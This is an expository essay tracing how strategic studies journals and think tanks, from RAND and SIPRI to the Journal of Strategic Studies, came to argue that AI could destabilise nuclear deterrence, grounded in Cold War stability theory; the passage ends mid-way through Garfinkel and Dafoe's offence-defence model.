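# AI and nuclear escalation in strategic studies journals: how the claims gained standing and how they have aged

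## What did scholars already believe about nuclear stability before AI?

From about 2015, scholars in strategic studies, the academic field concerned with war, deterrence and military policy, argued that artificial intelligence could make nuclear war more likely. They said it could expose hidden missiles and submarines, leave leaders less time to decide, or introduce errors into the systems that warn of an attack. Understanding why strategy journals took these claims seriously so early, and judging how well the claims have held up, requires knowing an older theory of nuclear stability. American economists, political scientists and sociologists developed that theory between the late 1950s and the early 1990s.

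Most of the arguments appeared in a few strategic studies journals. *International Security*, edited at Harvard, and the *Journal of Strategic Studies* are peer-reviewed and publish mostly political scientists. *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, and the US Air Force's *Strategic Studies Quarterly* are also meant for officials, officers and think-tank analysts. An article in any of the four can reach people who plan nuclear forces as well as people who study them.

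### Deterrence by retaliation

A state deters a nuclear attack by convincing the attacker that it would suffer unbearable damage in return. In the 1950s many politicians and commentators thought that deterrence was automatic once both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had compared the two countries to scorpions in a bottle. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research corporation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, disagreed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He reasoned that a Soviet planner would first attack the American bombers on their bases, so only the force that survived could deter the attack. A peacetime count of weapons is a poor guide to the size of that force.

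One commentator had written that even ten thousand Soviet missiles would not make aggression sensible against an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the ten bombers were spread over ten sites, each in a shelter that could survive at the edge of a bomb crater, a bomber's chance of surviving the attack aimed at it would be on the order of one in a million.

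A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an enemy's first strike. Wohlstetter identified six hurdles, all of which a force must clear to deter an attack. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the first strike, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters. The later articles on AI focused on surviving the first strike and on making and communicating the decision to retaliate.

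Survivability is the likelihood that enough weapons outlast an attack to strike back, and states increase it by hardening, hiding and moving their weapons. Hardening means putting a missile in a concrete silo, so that only a very close hit destroys it. The best place to hide is the sea, where missile submarines (nuclear-powered submarines that carry ballistic missiles) survive by staying undetected. On land, a mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, has little armour and survives by moving often. Wohlstetter saw that each method had drawbacks. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and one missile costing about sixteen million could destroy it if it had no other protection. Even allowing for misses, the cost ratio favoured the attacker by at least ten to one. Platforms that moved and hid survived well, but their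 commanders might never receive the order to fire, because an enemy could jam the radio links or destroy the communication centres.

Attacks meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces are called counterforce. The theory of nuclear stability ranks weapons by their usefulness for such attacks, in a way that most people find perverse. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (1980), an economist who had also worked at RAND, wrote that schemes against surprise attack protect weapons rather than people. He reasoned that a missile able to hit only cities gives its owner no motive to strike first, whereas a missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles does. He therefore found missile submarines reassuring, even Soviet ones. He wrote that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, but that Americans should perhaps hope it found none.

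A large number of missiles could protect a force in the same way. Suppose that a defender needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To prevent retaliation, the attacker must fire just over 200 missiles if the defender has 200, more than 800 if the defender has 400, and more than 2,400 if the defender has 800. A treaty that cut both sides to small forces could therefore make a first strike easier. The same reasoning implied that a secure force could become vulnerable, since better accuracy defeats hardening and better sensors defeat concealment. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made this argument in 2017.

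### The pressure to strike first

Strategic stability, in the narrow sense, means that nuclear rivals have no incentive to strike first, though some authors use the term more broadly. Crisis stability is the part of it that concerns pressure to strike during a confrontation. Wohlstetter compared a lack of crisis stability to a gun duel in the old West. If whoever fires first can disarm the other, waiting is very risky for both, even if neither wants a fight.

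A small example makes the logic exact. The numbers are illustrative. A leader in a crisis must choose between striking and waiting. Waiting costs 0 if peace holds and 100 if the rival strikes first. Striking first costs S, because some of the rival's weapons survive and come back. If the leader believes that the rival will strike with probability p, waiting has an expected cost of 100 × p. Striking costs S whatever the rival had in mind. The leader gains by striking when

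100 × p > S, or p > S/100.

Suppose a leader loses 100 if the rival strikes first, S if he strikes first, and nothing if there is peace. If both sides have secure forces, the striker suffers almost as much as the victim, so S might be 98. The leader should then strike only if he is more than 98 per cent sure that an attack is coming. Even at 90 per cent, his expected loss is 90 if he waits and 98 if he strikes. If the rival's missiles are exposed, a first strike would destroy most of them, so S might be 40, and the threshold drops to 40 per cent. A leader who thinks an attack is as likely as not then does better by striking, with a loss of 40 against an expected 50, although he would still prefer peace to any war.

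This is a simplified form of a scheme from Ellsberg (1960), *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. Ellsberg, the RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, called the threshold the "critical risk" and showed that one side's weapons can lower the other side's threshold. His case was the American plan to put unprotected medium-range missiles in Europe, which would make an American first strike more damaging. In the terms of the example, the Soviet loss from being struck might rise from 100 to 140 while S stayed at 98, and the Soviet threshold would fall from 98 per cent to 70. Soviet leaders would also have more reason to expect a strike, since missiles too exposed to survive an attack are mainly useful for shooting first. Ellsberg called the scheme "a machine for asking useful questions" and did not treat it as a forecast. Its payoffs are guesses about what leaders value, which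 nobody can measure.

People often add a further step, in which each side's fear of attack increases the other's. Schelling's famous example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other expects him to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) tried to derive this spiral from rational choice, but failed in the simplest case. He gave each player a known chance of attacking irrationally and had both otherwise choose rationally. Both stayed at peace when that chance was 20 per cent each and attacked at once when it was 80 per cent. At his payoffs the switch came at 50 per cent, and worrying about the other's worry changed nothing above or below that point.

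Schelling found that the spiral returned once he assumed nervous players or imperfect warning systems. A radar crew can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and at a given level of spending, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A state that grows more afraid of surprise will demand less evidence before it reacts, which raises the chance that it attacks by mistake. Its rival then has reason to do the same, and depending on the numbers, the process either settles or keeps escalating. Both would be safer with less sensitive settings, but neither can verify the other's, because they depend largely on how officers will judge evidence on the day. Schelling also noted that better warning technology could, in some cases, raise the risk of false alarm for both sides.

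### Warning, accidents and wars that nobody intends

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, people and links that warn of attack and carry launch orders. A government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack may plan to launch on warning, firing them when sensors detect incoming missiles rather than waiting for those missiles to land. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so leaders would have only minutes to decide. Wohlstetter explained that the air force could send bombers towards their targets with orders to turn back unless told to continue, but that nobody could reliably recall a missile. Launch on warning therefore protects against surprise attack but leaves a country exposed to false alarms, such as the one in 1983 when Soviet satellites falsely indicated an American missile launch. Schelling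 (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, favoured forces that did not have to be launched on warning.

Wohlstetter thought some danger would remain even with survivable forces. Putting forces on higher alert, spreading them out and keeping them moving all help to deter a deliberate attack, but he warned that these measures also raise the risk of an unintended one. As early as 1958 he listed shrinking decision time among the causes.

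Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, shifted attention from the first hour of a nuclear war to the conventional war that might come before it. He studied inadvertent escalation, in which a war grows beyond what either side intended because one side's deliberate acts look to the other like a larger threat. Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War*, an article in *International Security*, argued that NATO navies hunting Soviet attack submarines north of Norway would also endanger the missile submarines on which Moscow relied for retaliation. Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, extended the argument to land and air warfare in Europe. He argued that ordinary military operations could naturally create pressure to use nuclear weapons, even if nothing malfunctioned and no leader wanted it. The Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank, lists the book among the most important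 works on nuclear entanglement, the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces that makes such misreadings possible.

Fear of this kind of escalation can also hold states back. A school of thought known as the nuclear revolution maintains that neither side can win a war once both have secure second-strike forces, and that major war between them is therefore unlikely. *Just Like Yesterday New Critiques of the Nuclear Revolution* (2023) reviews four books by sceptics, who doubt that reasoning but agree that such wars are unlikely. It argues that parts of their evidence support the idea that leaders avoid fighting because they cannot be sure of controlling it. Scholars writing about AI therefore inherited a dispute that mattered to their work, over how much a loss of control frightens leaders into caution and how much it drives them to escalate.

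In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that disaster is built into certain systems. Their parts interact in ways no designer foresaw, and events follow one another too quickly for operators to correct faults, so small failures that would be harmless alone can combine into a disaster. Extra safety devices do not reliably help, since each adds more parts and more possible interactions.

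Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested Perrow's idea on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared it with a more hopeful school, which held that organisations with good training, backups and a strong safety culture can run hazardous technology almost without error. He found a long list of near misses in the archives. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that the record supported Perrow. A defender of the hopeful school can reply that the interceptors did stop, and that no accident has yet started a nuclear war.

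### What "AI" meant between 2015 and 2020

Scholars who brought AI into this theory had a narrower technology in mind than the term now suggests. Around 2012, neural networks trained on large sets of labelled examples became good at recognizing patterns, first in speech and then in images. For a strategist, the obvious uses were finding missile launchers in satellite photographs and the faint traces of submarines in ocean noise. Data fusion, which merges radar returns, photographs and intercepted signals into a single picture, seemed likely to produce results fast enough for a commander to act on. Autonomous aircraft and boats, which steer themselves, might watch wide areas or follow a submarine for weeks without a crew.

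In the example, all of this affects S, because striking first does the attacker less harm when the rival can no longer hide his weapons. The same pattern recognition, used in a warning system, is a new way of telling planes from seagulls, with its own mistakes. Some authors also wrote "AI" when they meant automation in general, or discussed it together with hypersonic missiles and cyber weapons, so it is not always clear how much of a predicted danger they attributed to machine learning and how much to better sensors. Chatbots hardly figured in the early articles, most of which were in print before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

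## Which articles first brought AI risk into strategic studies journals?

The answer depends on whether an article must name artificial intelligence to count. From 2014, journals published arguments that better sensors and data processing were exposing hidden missiles and submarines, with little or no mention of AI. Articles about machine decisions followed in 2017, mostly about robotic weapons in conventional war. The fullest early study of AI and nuclear war was a 2018 RAND paper, not a journal article.

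### Nuclear planners and computers before 2014

Strategists had been thinking about machines and nuclear war for decades before AI risk reached strategic studies journals. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, began their history in 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon predicted that work on chess programs would soon lead to machines for making strategic decisions in simplified military operations. The US Air Force supported the earliest working AI programs later that decade. In 1960 the RAND strategist Herman Kahn illustrated how not to conduct nuclear strategy by imagining a "doomsday machine", a computer that would recognise an unacceptable provocation and retaliate by itself.

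Real projects were more modest. In the late 1980s an American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, against the Soviet Union's new mobile launchers. The programs would have turned reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans for B-2 crews to carry out, and no computer would have controlled a weapon. Geist and Lohn judged that if the United States had built this system and all the others planned around it, they would have severely challenged the survivability of the Soviet arsenal.

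Soviet leaders feared an American strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. They reportedly considered a system that would launch the surviving missiles automatically if it could not reach the political leadership. They seem to have rejected it in favor of Perimetr, which passes launch authority to commanders in the field and always requires a human decision. Russian state media have since claimed that Perimetr uses some kind of AI.

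Little came of the American plan because AI in the twentieth century seldom worked well outside laboratory demonstrations. But about 25 years before the articles appeared, governments had considered using AI to find hidden weapons and to automate parts of retaliation, the two uses that later worried scholars.

### Sensors and data, 2014 to 2017

The *Journal of Strategic Studies* published *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2014) online in 2014 and in print the next year. Geist and Lohn's reference list dates it to August 2012, which cannot be right because the acknowledgements mention a 2013 conference. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, two American academics, argued that the United States had been much better at finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than scholars believed. Three anonymous reviewers read the manuscript, and the article won the journal's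 Amos Perlmutter prize.

Long and Green wrote about underwater microphones, intercepted radio traffic, stealthy drones and ground sensors, but their argument did not involve AI. Their closest example was an American system, developed for the war in Iraq, that combined interceptions from the ground, aircraft and satellites to locate a telephone caller in real time. They thought it would work equally well on signals from a missile unit.

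Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, came closer to discussing AI, though he did not use the term. He published *The Cyber Threat to Nuclear Stability* in the spring 2016 issue of the journal *Orbis* and explained its thesis in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016). He reasoned that a missile in a silo needs only the order to fire, whereas a mobile one also needs orders on where, when and how to move. Guards and warhead crews usually travel with it in separate vehicles, and they all have to communicate, mostly by radio.

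Bracken took his examples of how to find missile launchers from policing and commerce. Police cars carry cameras that read thousands of number plates in a few minutes, and police use fake phone masts to make mobile phones reveal their position. Uber sends drivers to districts that it expects to be busy, and a missile hunter could send drones to the areas where launchers are most likely to appear. Insurers give each driver a risk score and estimate the size of a payout, and an attacker could score each launcher by its chance of being found and the warheads it carries. Bracken called data analytics the linchpin, because without it a search would find launchers only by luck. He listed computer vision among the technologies but called the whole collection "cyber", though much of it would now be called AI.

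A year later, *International Security* published *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press 2017), on how new technology makes secure arsenals vulnerable. The article's summary does not mention AI. It ends by recommending that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal, so Lieber and Press saw the new technology as an American advantage as well as a danger.

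These three works belong in the chronology because they supplied the argument that later authors attached to AI, though none was written as an article about AI risk. Geist and Lohn made the connection explicit, citing Long and Green and a later essay by Bracken.

### Autonomous weapons, 2016 to 2018

A separate line of work began with weapons that choose their own targets. In April 2016, days before a United Nations meeting on such weapons in Geneva, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer (2016) warned that autonomous weapons would bring an arms race and make crises harder to control. Their article, *Speed kills!*, was a guest post on the academic blog *Duck of Minerva*. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of such weapons.

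Altmann and Sauer developed the post into *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, published in the October–November 2017 issue of *Survival*. The article keeps the post's order of argument, its example of software that takes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, and its call for a ban, but adds much more evidence. It is the earliest journal article in this chronology whose main subject is machines that decide for themselves. Altmann and Sauer turn to nuclear weapons late in the article, when they consider what would happen if swarms of small armed drones could threaten missile submarines or nuclear command systems. They came to the subject as advocates of a ban as well as scholars, though that does not make their analysis wrong.

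*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) brought the subject to *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. Nathan Leys, then a law student at Yale, based its five fictional crises on real ones. In one, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet and Moscow blames the targeting software. Nobody can check the claim, which gives Washington an excuse not to retaliate. In another, an American robot aircraft rams a Chinese drone that has come too close to a piloted fighter. Leys expected both governments to react more mildly than if a pilot had died, but also to send out more patrols, making crises more likely but less dangerous.

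A third case concerns replacing American troops in South Korea with robot sentries. Schelling had argued that a small garrison makes an alliance credible because its soldiers can die, and robots cannot die. Leys feared that South Korea would trust the American commitment less and might build nuclear weapons. The humanitarian intervention case concerns whether robots would make it easier to enforce a threat. In the last crisis, American robot submarines, cut off from their commanders, sink a Chinese cruiser after a ceasefire. AI is central to all five cases and nuclear weapons are marginal. The results also vary, since an ambiguous malfunction helps calm one crisis and prolongs another.

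### The RAND study of 2018

Geist, a historian of Russia, and Lohn, an engineer, examined how AI might affect the nuclear balance by 2040 as part of a RAND project on that year's security problems. RAND held three workshops for them in May and June 2017 with AI researchers, nuclear specialists and officials.

The 16 people who met in Santa Monica, many of them from RAND, started from the premise that world politics in 2040 would be easier to predict than AI. They worked through four futures: Russia gains a large lead in strategic arms after the New START treaty collapses, China draws level with the United States and Russia, Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons and forces an invading Indian army to withdraw, and a collapsing North Korea lashes out at its neighbours. For each future, they listed every side's forces and sensors and looked for places where a state would want AI. They seemed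 to agree that AI would make a standoff less stable, but assumed that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter.

Nineteen people in San Francisco disagreed over whether AI could track an enemy's launchers. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought it could. Another group doubted it, arguing that most machine-learning systems can be deceived and that states would use this to hide their launchers. That group included a prominent researcher on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot tell from real examples. Some AI researchers also suggested that governments could control AI through the few factories that make graphics processors, but many others doubted this.

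The 15 participants in Arlington, Virginia, included officials from the Army, the Pentagon and the State Department. When asked how to defeat an AI that hunted launchers, they proposed attacking its sensors and communications rather than its software. Most were sceptical of arms control for AI itself, and many thought such control would need measures as extreme as interning researchers.

Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions into three camps. Complacents thought the tasks were too hard for AI, because data on launchers are scarce, decoys are plentiful, and interpreting a nuclear crisis would take general human intelligence. Alarmists wanted to keep AI out of every nuclear decision, and thought a tracking system could do harm merely because a rival believed it worked. Subversionists stressed that an enemy can trick AI. This could restore a state's trust in its launchers if it knows how to fool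 the tracker, or tempt it to strike if it thinks it can fool an enemy's warning system.

A group of fifty invited people cannot show how common each view was among experts. Geist and Lohn suspected that they had too few Complacents, since the AI engineers who came probably cared more about safety than most of their colleagues. They also set aside two possible futures as of little use to nuclear planners. If AI stalled, not much would change, and if it became a superintelligence that surpassed people at everything, its effect on nuclear strategy would be trivial beside its other consequences. Their analysis covers the futures in between, in which AI is very capable but still makes mistakes.

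In one of their two worked cases, the hunt for mobile launchers, Geist and Lohn used a RAND model of sensors, weapon speeds and blast areas. The target moves while the weapon is in the air. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour, for example, can be 5 kilometres away after ten minutes, so on open ground the attacker must cover almost 80 square kilometres. A five-minute flight halves the distance and cuts the area to a quarter. They reported that destroying one launcher with high assurance after a ten-minute flight would take three 475-kiloton warheads from American submarine missiles, or five of the smaller 100-kiloton type. Accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby could do it with one or two warheads, and with a flight of a few minutes even conventional munitions might be enough.

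AI can help an attacker find a launcher but cannot shorten a weapon's flight to it. The attacker would therefore have to station weapons close to the launchers, where the defender would notice them and might decide to fire its own missiles before they were destroyed. The chance to attack would last only minutes, so the attacker would feel hurried too. Geist and Lohn saw hope in the same figures, because states could make a verifiable agreement not to base such weapons within a certain distance of one another's launchers. The RAND research behind the figures is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions.

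They also argued that a tracking system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that works, because it adds to uncertainty. In the critical-risk example, a leader acts on his estimate of what a first strike would destroy, and that estimate can be badly wrong. The argument is sound within its limits but hard to test. If a tracker can destabilise whether it works, half works or exists only in a rival's fears, little evidence about what AI can really do would refute the claim.

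Geist and Lohn used Russia as evidence that fear leads states to change their nuclear forces. In November 2015 Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, a briefing slide of Status-6, a huge nuclear-powered torpedo designed to steer itself across an ocean and around American defences. Russian planners probably meant it as a last means of retaliation, while Western observers saw a doomsday weapon. Russia was also building the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile of a class it had once planned to abandon. Geist and Lohn took this as a sign that Moscow doubted its mobile launchers and was preparing to fire while under attack. The accuracy of American weapons and American missile defence may explain both decisions without AI.

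The other case is the trusted adviser, a program with no connection to the launchers that advises leaders on whether to escalate. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI would play at least some parts of military wargames better than people. DeepMind's AlphaGo had just beaten the world champion at Go, and the company was working on a program to play StarCraft, a computer game that more closely resembles war. Commanders who had seen such results might rate a machine's advice as highly as a human adviser's, or higher. Some workshop participants were sure that no leader would let a computer influence a nuclear decision. Others could easily imagine it, and younger participants seemed more at ease with the idea.

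Such trust could be misplaced for two reasons. Nobody has ever fought a nuclear exchange, so there are no real data to train the AI on, although human advisers lack them too. An enemy would also gain by corrupting the AI's advice, which is rarely true of a navigation app. The enemy could hack the system or spoil its training data, for instance by behaving for years in a way that sets a false precedent. Without gaining access, it could also feed the trained system misleading inputs, such as a particular pattern of troop movements. An enemy might even attack if it believed it had found a pattern of missile launches that the AI would classify as harmless. Testers would have to foresee every trick, which Geist and Lohn called impossible, though they noted that every military system faces the same demand.

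Geist and Lohn gave nearly as much thought to how AI might help. Better warning systems could prevent false alarms like that of 1983. Better intelligence would make a surprise attack harder to prepare and might allow smaller arsenals, provided that both sides had it and neither meant harm. A state could even share its AI adviser's algorithm with its rival to prevent miscalculation, but the rival might then push right up to the point where the program would recommend retaliation. Workshop participants thought that the danger would be greatest just after AI made something new possible, and would shrink as the systems improved or people learned their limits. Geist and Lohn did not predict which outcome would prevail.

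### From a special issue to AI by name, 2019 and 2020

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) addressed the question in Boulanin (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a volume of essays from a May 2018 workshop. Its 14 contributors came from Europe, Russia and the United States, and SIPRI planned two more volumes by South Asian and East Asian experts. Several contributors thought that recent advances in AI worsened existing nuclear dangers without creating new ones. The contributors broadly agreed that the most likely problem was that armed forces would overrate brittle software.

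In the same year, the *Journal of Strategic Studies* devoted an issue to emerging technologies and strategic stability. The editors thought commentators had raised alarm without much systematic research. They asked whether cyber weapons, autonomous weapons, 3D printing, hypersonic vehicles and remote sensing would make the world more dangerous, and invited answers that drew on international relations theory, historical data and several other methods. They used the term "strategic stability" broadly, to cover conventional as well as nuclear weapons and everything between peace and war.

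Among the contributors, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined how the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides invest more. Michael Horowitz wrote about autonomous weapons, speed and deterrence, and his was the only article mainly about autonomous weapons. Heather Williams wrote about arms control between states with different kinds of weapons, and Tristan Volpe examined the consequences when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Jacquelyn Schneider studied how militaries come to depend on the digital technology that makes them more powerful, and Caitlin Talmadge studied escalation during wars. The editors concluded that new technologies affect stability in several, sometimes contradictory ways that depend on conditions, a more cautious finding than that of most earlier articles.

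AI itself became a prominent subject in strategic studies journals with the work of the political scientist James Johnson. In 2020 he published *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* and an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on delegating strategic decisions to machines.

| Date | Work | Venue | Type of venue | Claim | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
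| 2014 (online) | Long and Green | *Journal of Strategic Studies* | Peer-reviewed journal | The United States can find hidden missiles and submarines better than scholars think | Absent from the argument |
| Spring 2016 | Bracken | *Orbis* | Edited journal | Commercial data technology exposes mobile missiles | Computer vision and data analytics, under the label "cyber" |
| April 2016 | Altmann and Sauer | *Duck of Minerva* | Academic blog | Autonomous weapons speed up arms races and crises | Central |
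| Spring 2017 | Lieber and Press | *International Security* | Peer-reviewed journal | New technology makes arsenals easier to destroy | Absent from the summary |
| Autumn 2017 | Altmann and Sauer | *Survival* | Edited journal | Autonomous weapons make crises less stable, perhaps up to nuclear war | Central |
| Spring 2018 | Leys | *Strategic Studies Quarterly* | Edited journal | Autonomous weapons can calm a crisis or inflame it | Central, with few nuclear passages |
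| 2018 | Geist and Lohn | RAND | Think tank | By 2040 AI could upset nuclear stability, even if it only seems to work | Central |
| May 2019 | Boulanin | SIPRI | Think tank | AI worsens known nuclear dangers | Central |
| 2019 | Special issue | *Journal of Strategic Studies* | Peer-reviewed journal | New technologies have mixed and conditional effects | One technology among several |
| 2020 | Johnson | *Strategic Studies Quarterly* and *Journal of Strategic Studies* | Edited journal and peer-reviewed journal | AI could make nuclear escalation likelier | Central and in a title |

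### Were these the first AI risk claims that journals accepted?

Journals in other fields had discussed the risks of autonomous weapons before Altmann and Sauer's article appeared in *Survival* in 2017. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots*, published in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2007, argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's war crimes. In 2012 the *International Review of the Red Cross* published Peter Asaro's case for banning such weapons on human rights grounds. Altmann and Sauer described the technical, legal and ethical literature as growing rapidly and stability as neglected. Boulanin likewise observed that much of the writing on military AI was connected to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which deal with conventional arms.

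Strategic studies journals had linked cyberwar to nuclear danger before they linked AI to it. In 2011 *Strategic Studies Quarterly* published an article by the political scientist Stephen Cimbala on cyberwar and the management of nuclear crises. Bracken's 2016 article belongs to that discussion as much as to the one on AI.

Priority within strategic studies is harder to judge, because nearly everyone claimed it. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that stability had received little systematic attention, though they allowed for exceptions. Leys wrote in 2018 that the strategic effects of autonomous weapons were relatively unexamined. In 2019 SIPRI's director wrote that nobody had yet systematically documented the effect of new technologies on nuclear risk, and the editors of the special issue made a similar complaint. Authors have an incentive to describe their subject as neglected, and some of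 them had evidently overlooked the others' work. Still, their agreement suggests that the literature was thin. A defensible claim is that, among these works, nuclear vulnerability entered the journals in 2014, autonomous weapons in 2017, and AI by name as a threat to nuclear stability by 2020, by which time RAND and SIPRI had already published on it.

In May 2019, a bibliometric study searched Web of Science, a large index of scholarly work, for publications on AI together with national security, national defence or the military. It found 100 and analysed 94 of them. The oldest dated from 1991 and dealt with expert systems and decision support. Hardly any year before 2017 had as many as five publications, and 2017 had 14. Of the 100, 35 fell under engineering and 31 under computer science, against 11 under international relations and 6 under government and law, with some in more than one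 category. The study lists the journals that published at least two of the papers, and none of the four main strategic studies journals is among them.

The counts suggest that scholars of war came late to a subject that engineers had worked on for a quarter of a century. They cannot establish who first warned of nuclear danger, because the search depended on the words used. It would miss an article on counterforce that never mentions AI, and could miss one that refers only to "autonomous weapons". It would also usually miss think-tank reports. The counts also do not show whether scholars found a claim convincing. The work most cited in the 94 publications was a book on superintelligence, a possibility that Geist and Lohn had set aside as of little use to nuclear planners.

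## Why did the journals accept these claims early?

The simplest explanation is that the claims were already familiar. Each of the main warnings about AI and nuclear war took an argument that deterrence scholars had debated for decades and applied it to a new technology. Editors and reviewers could judge such an article with the knowledge they had, whatever they thought of AI. This explanation fits the texts well, but it is harder to confirm as the real reason for publication because editors seldom say publicly why they accept an article.

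### Old arguments with a new technology

The closest match is between the worry about AI that finds hidden weapons and the older worry about counterforce. Geist and Lohn wrote that AI need only "cast doubt on the credibility of retaliation at some level of conflict" to upset stability, and a writer in the 1970s could have said the same of accurate warheads. In the critical-risk example, a better tracker lowers S, the cost of striking first, just as a more accurate warhead would. Geist and Lohn granted that the problem was "not unique to this particular technology" but thought AI made it more acute because it was advancing fast and affected so many parts of nuclear strategy. They also quoted Bracken, who expected technologies such as AI to "undermine minimum deterrence strategies", meaning the policy of keeping only enough weapons to retaliate.

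Warnings about the speed of machines repeat the fear of surprise attack. Grauer (2020), reviewing the special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in *Article Review 137*, summarised Michael Horowitz's argument that very fast autonomous weapons could tempt a state to shoot first. The state might also hold back, because it cannot be sure that its own weapons will work or how the enemy's are programmed to respond. Both effects fit Ellsberg's inequality, because S falls if a fast first salvo disables more of the enemy's force and rises with doubt about one's own weapons or about an automatic reply.

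Jacquelyn Schneider's article in the same issue follows a similar pattern. It argues that depending on a central computer network makes armed forces stronger but also gives the enemy a single target, so both sides have a reason to strike first in a crisis. A more dispersed network weakens that incentive. Wohlstetter had identified the same problem with bombers parked on known bases.

Geist and Lohn even kept the old term for AI in conventional war, writing that reconnaissance systems or weapons using AI could "increase the chances of inadvertent escalation". In the route they described, AI might help precise conventional weapons destroy missiles in silos, and a threat to use conventional weapons is easier to believe than a nuclear threat. The threatened state might give in, but it might also fire its missiles before losing them, retaliate after an attack that only partly succeeded, or use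 a weapon by accident during the crisis. The Soviet commanders in Posen's account faced much the same choice.

The fit is loosest for automated warning. Perrow and Sagan wrote about ordinary faults that combine inside an organisation, as in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, which Geist and Lohn cited. But much of Geist and Lohn's worry about AI advisers concerned an enemy who deliberately feeds the program false inputs, and no enemy caused the Duluth incident. Some of their workshop participants distrusted AI advisers for a different reason: they had seen earlier attempts to write algorithms for related tasks, and had found that the results were inept and ignored the emotional and ethical sides of a decision. A reviewer who knew Sagan's book would have recognised the argument about combined faults but had to take the rest on trust.

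One early article does not fit neatly into deterrence theory, which assumes that leaders on both sides fear the consequences of war. In 2018 *Survival*, an established strategy journal, published an essay on AI by Kenneth Payne, a British scholar of strategy. According to *Security Politics and Artificial Intelligence*, a research review by the Turkish political scientist Bahcecik, Payne argued that strategy had always rested on human psychology, even in the nuclear age. He therefore counted only two revolutions in strategy, the spread of human cognitive abilities and the arrival of AI. He doubted that an algorithm could grasp the idea of "good enough", which left it unclear how commanders would control one that acted for them. Familiar ideas evidently helped authors get published, but *Survival* did not require them.

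### A test case from AI governance

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) is a better test than any article by a nuclear specialist, because neither author was known for work on nuclear weapons. Both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and the year before Dafoe had published a research agenda for AI governance, the study of how societies should manage AI. They presented their article in the special issue as a contribution to an old theory. AI first appears in the last sentence of the abstract, and the three keywords are offence-defence theory, emerging technologies and strategic stability. An earlier draft from May 2019 opened by calling the offence-defence balance "a central concept" for understanding what new technologies mean for security.

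The offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when attack is easier, states feel more threatened by one another and become more willing to strike first. Later scholars measured the balance as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe noticed that this definition assumes the ratio stays the same as both sides spend more, so that $6 million would just defeat $2 million, and they asked whether that is true.

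A wall that covers half of a country's border is almost useless, because an attacker can go round it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that France was in roughly this position in 1940. The Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of cost, and doubling both sides' resources might have favoured the defence.

To make the idea exact they used a contest success function, which gives the success an attacker can expect, E[S], from the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. One of their two main models concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A system has N flaws. Each side finds flaws at random, one for each unit of effort, and the defender repairs those it finds. The attacker's expected number of zero days is then

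E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed.

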